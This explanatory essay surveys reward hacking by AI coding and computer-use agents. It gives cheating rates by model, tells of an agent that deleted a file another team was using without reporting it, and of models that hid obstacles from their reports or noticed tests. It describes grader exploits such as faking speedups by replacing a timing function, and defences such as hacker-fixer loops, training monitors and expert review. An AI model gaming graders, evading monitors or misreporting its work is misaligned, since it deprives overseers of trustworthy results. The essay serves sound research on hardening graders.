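In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often models cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives further rates from the same tracker:

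| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | iAfrica |

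Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The lowest rates therefore probably rest on a handful of runs, and the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little. The definition of cheating is wider than METR's. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. That counts as cheating even though the agent did not touch any scoring program.

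The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so a high rate is not an unavoidable result of current training methods. The rates alone do not show what the developers with lower rates did differently. They may have written better tests, paid experts to read more outputs or trained against cheating directly.

A low rate can also mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR wrote in June that it would worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable habits, because they might have learned to evade detection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with those models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour at work. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out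 of reports on their work. An expert who judges a long task from the model's summary would miss those obstacles.

Developers publish rates of their own, often from tasks that have no honest solution, where every pass must come from an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for two models:

| Tasks and instructions | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
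|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, no added instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding tasks, told not to cheat | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, neutral instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, told not to cheat | 3.8% | 31.6% |

These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because an agent that can't succeed honestly has more to gain from cheating. The instruction reduced cheating by Mythos Preview by nearly half on the coding tasks and by about 70% on the computer-use tasks. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 cheated slightly less on the coding tasks but more on the computer-use tasks, so developers can't assume that a written prohibition will work on the next model.

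Outsiders usually can't check such figures, and developers sometimes get them wrong. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave incorrect numbers for impossible coding tasks when it was released in May (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic published the right numbers on 5 August in the report on a later model and corrected the original card on 2 September.

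## Trials that combine tests with expert review

*The Verification Horizon* rates graders on three properties. Scalability is whether a grader can produce grades cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the grades reflect. Robustness is whether the grades stay faithful on unusual outputs and as a model learns to score well. The Qwen Team argues that most graders have only two of the three. Tests lack faithfulness, expert review lacks scalability, and language-model judges lack robustness because a stronger model can exploit them.

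That is a reason to combine graders. In the trials so far, researchers have mostly used judgment to check the test, often with a language model judging in place of an expert. No trial covered here divided a fixed number of expert hours between writing tests and reviewing outputs, then compared the trained models.

### Finding weak tests before training

Before training a model on MBPP, Zhang had it write 16 programs per exercise and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted which exercises would later reward false passes during training. Across 216 exercises the rank correlation was 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering), and 0.81 and 0.70 for the two other model families. On the 77 exercises that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

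False passes were concentrated in a few exercises. Zhang calculated that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false passes, but did not repair the suites. Zhang ranked the suites by false passes counted during training, which a developer wouldn't know beforehand, and some of the 18 rank high only because the extra tests are faulty. The repairs would probably not have improved the model much, since training on the extra tests throughout gained only 0.20 points.

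An audit of sixteen samples per exercise misses some gaps in the tests. Training exposed false passes in 74 exercises that the audit had rated clean, typically based on 14 passing programs each. If 19% of an exercise's passing programs are false passes, a sample of 14 will contain none about one time in twenty.

The audit took little expert time because the stronger tests already existed. Without them, an expert would have to read the programs that passed. That would take 100 hours if half of the 4,000 samples passed and each took three minutes to check.

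The Qwen Team used an AI agent to check the tasks themselves. The agent receives the instructions, the tests and a working copy of the project, and can run commands. It decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The researchers measured its accuracy against human labels on both questions. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% on clarity but only 81% on matching. Showing it the reference fix raised recall on matching from 79% to 87%. All the recall figures for matching are multiples of 1/47, so the labelled set probably had only 47 positive cases, and the improvement came from four of them.

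The researchers then trained a model only on tasks the agent had approved. Compared with training on unfiltered tasks, this raised scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The method uses human judgment efficiently, because the researchers needed only a small number of labels to check an agent that can screen a very large collection of tasks. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so the gain there is harder to interpret.

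### Repairs written by a model

The first version of Rajan's paper reported that an automated pipeline had repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60 in model fees. Rajan has since withdrawn that claim. Three of the 11 tasks already accepted only the correct fix, so they didn't need repair. When Rajan ran the new tests for the other eight, they confirmed only two repairs.

In the pipeline, a language model first wrote tests meant to reject a known wrong patch. A program then ran each test on the reference fix and discarded those the fix failed. Finally, a model judge read the remaining tests and voted on whether they would reject the wrong patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, the fix failed 65 (61.9%). Some of these had a wrong import path, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

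The judge was unreliable too. In a run without the second step, it counted seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In the $3.60 run, another program had overwritten a file that the pipeline used, so 19 of the 20 target patches were not the ones Rajan had verified. The result of two in eight therefore reflects this bug as well as the quality of the tests.

Rajan now counts a repair only if running both patches shows that the reference fix passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. By this rule, the pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in one model's training data. It also produced them for all 23 tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro V2 that still accepted a wrong patch. Engineers had already spent 404 hours on that benchmark, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 tasks they repaired or removed.

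The reference fix, usually written by a human developer, makes this check possible. When Rajan's attacking model could not see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the correct fix. Punishing every patch the attacker called an exploit would have meant punishing good work almost a third of the time.

Even with this check, a test that rejects one wrong patch and accepts the reference fix may accept other wrong patches or reject other valid solutions. Also, language models alone decided which patches in the training data were wrong.

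Some faulty graders can't be fixed until an expert decides what the task requires. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the corrupted outputs through each task's grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and Rajan could fix four of them without further advice. The fifth accepted a map in which every value had been multiplied by 1.34. Setting a stricter limit requires knowing how much error is normal for the method.

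### Attacking a grader before training

Developers can also look for exploits deliberately. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three leading models to find shortcuts in 1,968 tasks that agents do through a computer's command line. The models passed 323 of them (16%) without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues then built a procedure in which models also make the repairs:

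1. A "hacker" model tries up to three times to pass without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model changes the grader to reject the successful exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the procedure undoes the change.

The procedure repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or reaches a round limit. In the main runs, the hacker can read the grader's code, which a model in training usually can't.

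The procedure worked best on KernelBench, a set of tasks that ask for fast programs for graphics chips. All the tasks shared one grader, which timed submissions with an ordinary Python function. A submission could appear infinitely fast by replacing that function with one that always returned zero. Another exploit slowed down the reference program, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the grader's code found this exploit twice, while none of the 49 attempts without the code found it.

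Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired KernelBench grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that had made the repairs. Gemini's attacks succeeded 76% of the time on the original grader and never on the repaired one. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which are less alike, repairs lowered its success rate from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave it descriptions of exploits that people had found in Terminal Bench, repairs lowered the rate only from 50% to 39%. People can evidently find exploits that the hacker model misses, which is a reason to have an expert attack a grader as well.

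The repairs also made graders too strict. For KernelBench, the researchers used a fixed reference solution as the solver. It didn't use the standard method recommended in the task instructions, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. The final grader rejected every attack and every honest attempt. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, which restored the honest pass rate to 98% and still blocked every attack. On Terminal Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the honest pass rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One repaired grader rejected valid solutions that added regularisation, a common technique for keeping a statistical model from fitting its data too closely.

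*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar procedure that first separates the grader from the agent's working environment so that the agent can't edit the grader. Rajan reports that the procedure reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Repairing a grader can't make it detect an action that leaves no trace. For example, one Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues did not train a model with the repaired graders, so their results don't show whether the repairs lead to better models.

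### Monitoring how the model got its answer

To keep their model from copying published fixes, the Qwen Team removed later changes from the project histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still retrieved a published solution online in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts in which the model tampered with the grading software passed only 41% of the time, probably because the researchers had already fixed many of the weaknesses that allowed tampering.

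The researchers therefore added a monitor to training. It checks the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, against a list of suspicious patterns such as opening the original fix on GitHub. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reads a sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new trick that recurs to the list. *The Verification Horizon* reports the following averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

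| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All that passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| All that the monitor flagged | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The third row, the sum of the first two, shows that the overall pass rate fell by almost eight points. Among attempts that the monitor did not flag, 65% passed without monitoring and 61% with it. So the share of unflagged passes rose mainly because the model stopped looking up solutions and made more attempts of its own, which were no more likely to succeed.

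These figures come from the same monitor that set the rewards. If the model learned a trick not on the list, passes that used it would count as clean. METR's warning about penalising only the cheating that a monitor recognises applies here too. The baseline may also look worse than it was, because a model that opens a suspicious page may still write its own fix.

An expert could test the result in 50 hours by reading 300 unflagged passes chosen at random, at ten minutes each. If the expert found no cheating, the true rate among unflagged passes would probably be under 1%.

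#### Can a fixed reward last?

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable, and that developers must keep improving the grader throughout training. Their own experiment provides some support, since without the monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of unflagged passes fell sharply. The extra gaps that Rajan's stronger attacker found are further evidence for their conclusion.

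The claim is too strong as a general law. The paper calls reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising an imperfect objective, but it cites Skalse and colleagues, who wrote that hackability does not guarantee hacking. False passes did not grow even in Zhang's longer runs. A complete specification can also remain useful as models improve. The repaired sorting test from the start would grade a much stronger model just as well, provided the model couldn't tamper with it. The claim is more plausible for tasks whose requirements nobody can write down in full, which include most long software projects.

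### A trusted grader for some of the training

An expert could also replace the test's grades from time to time. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their faulty arithmetic checkers by using the intact checker for some training steps. When the fault had only stalled learning, as with the near misses, using the intact checker for one step in ten was enough for the model to keep improving, though more slowly than with the intact checker alone. When the fault rewarded the word "python", the same rate only postponed the collapse slightly, and the researchers had to use the intact checker every second step to prevent it.

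The selection equation roughly explains the difference. If a share c of the steps use the intact checker, a shortcut that never gives the right answer passes 1 − c of the time, and it becomes less common once honest attempts pass more often than that. When one step in ten uses the intact checker, honest accuracy has to exceed 90%, but the Qwen model reached only 85.6% even with a perfect checker. When one step in two does, honest accuracy has to exceed 50%, which the models reached fairly soon.

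In most cases, the models kept the habit that earned the false passes but learned to combine it with correct sums. The faulty checker then passed every answer, so the models learned nothing more from the training steps that used it. In this situation, the model's accuracy recovers, but the test remains just as easy to fool.

Human reviewers would take far too long to do this grading. Each step had 256 answers to grade, so grading one step in ten correctly over 500 steps would require 12,800 grades. At ten minutes each, that is more than 2,100 hours, and grading every second step correctly would take over 10,600. An expert who noticed the "python" trick could remove it from the checker in a few minutes.

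That comparison assumes the expert understands the fault. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers have tested most remedies for grading errors against only one kind of error, so a developer who doesn't know which kind they have can't simply choose the best remedy from the literature.

### Judgments from ordinary work

Some expert judgments take no extra time, as when a programmer rejects a coding assistant's last answer by telling it "no, revert it". *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team collected such replies from senior software engineers at their company who used an assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 exchanges. Excluding the opening requests, it labelled 20.0% of the replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral.

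The researchers then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on a private benchmark, while a model trained to imitate all the conversations equally scored 54.2% and 14.8%. The researchers report only the best saved version of each model, which may make both models look better than they are. The experts' judgments shaped the training, but test suites measured the result, so a model that had learned to please engineers without writing working code would probably have scored lower.

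The Qwen Team chose not to fit a reward model to this feedback because they expected a stronger model to exploit it. But their collection of conversations is also fixed, so it covers only mistakes that earlier models made. The engineers judged only what they noticed, so if the assistant introduced a bug that nobody found until the following month, their reply at the time was probably neutral.

For whole programs, the researchers used an AI agent as the grader and improved its written instructions by studying its mistakes. The first grader often read the code without running it, and sometimes repaired the program before grading it. After several revisions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the first revised version. Adding more rules after that reduced the figure to 59.6%, so an expert who adds an instruction for every fault can make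 such a grader worse.

### Splitting 100 expert hours

Suppose that an expert has 100 hours and spends 40 of them writing a test. The other 60 are enough to review 360 outputs at ten minutes each. If a share p of the outputs use an exploit, and the expert recognises it with probability a when reading one of them, the chance of finding it at least once in m random reviews is

$$1 - (1 - a\,p)^m$$

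The expert has a 95% chance of finding an exploit at least once when p, the share of outputs that use it, is about 3/(am), where m is the number of outputs reviewed and a is the chance that the expert recognises the exploit when it appears. With 360 reviews, an expert who always recognises the exploit will probably find it if at least 0.8% of outputs use it. If they recognise it only half the time, the threshold is 1.7%.

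The threshold doesn't depend on how many outputs the test grades, so a test that grades 320,000 rollouts needs no more reviews than one that grades 10,000. But if the test will grade only 320 rollouts, the expert could review all of them in 53 hours and wouldn't need a test. Combining tests with expert review is therefore most useful when many tasks share a grader. If each task has its own test, an exploit that works on one task makes up a tiny share of all outputs, and random reviews will probably miss it.

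The timing of expert review also matters. In the earlier shortcut example, honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the shortcut passes 95% of the time. Suppose the shortcut starts at one attempt in a thousand. If the expert does all 360 reviews at the start, they have a 30% chance of finding it. The table shows what happens if they instead review 60 outputs at each of six points during training.

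| Time | Shortcut's share of attempts | Chance of having found it | Chance if recognised half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 64% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 89% | 67% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 99% | 90% |

Spreading the reviews out works better because an exploit becomes easier to find as it grows. At time 5, the shortcut has replaced only about 4% of honest attempts, so the expert can repair the test before the model has lost much.

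Experts are more likely to find exploits if they review only outputs that passed the test. If one attempt in five passes, an exploit that appears in 0.8% of the passes appears in less than 0.2% of all attempts. But the experts would then miss correct work that the test rejects, so they should also review a few failures.

The budget leaves no time to fix what the reviews find. If the expert spent 30 hours reviewing and the other 30 on fixes, the threshold would rise from 0.8% to 1.7%. One sighting of a trick may also not be enough to act on, because an expert who misjudges 13% of outputs, the rate estimated earlier for physicians, would make about 47 mistakes in 360 reviews. For the expert to have a 95% chance of seeing the same trick three times in those reviews, it would have to appear in about 1.7% of outputs.

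Harder work takes longer to review, so the same hours cover fewer outputs. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes per review. At that pace, 60 hours covers 33 reviews, and the threshold rises to about 9%. Skimming each output in ten minutes would bring the number of reviews back to 360, but this helps only if the expert still recognises the exploit at least one time in eleven. If experts never recognise it, more reviews will not find it, however common it becomes.
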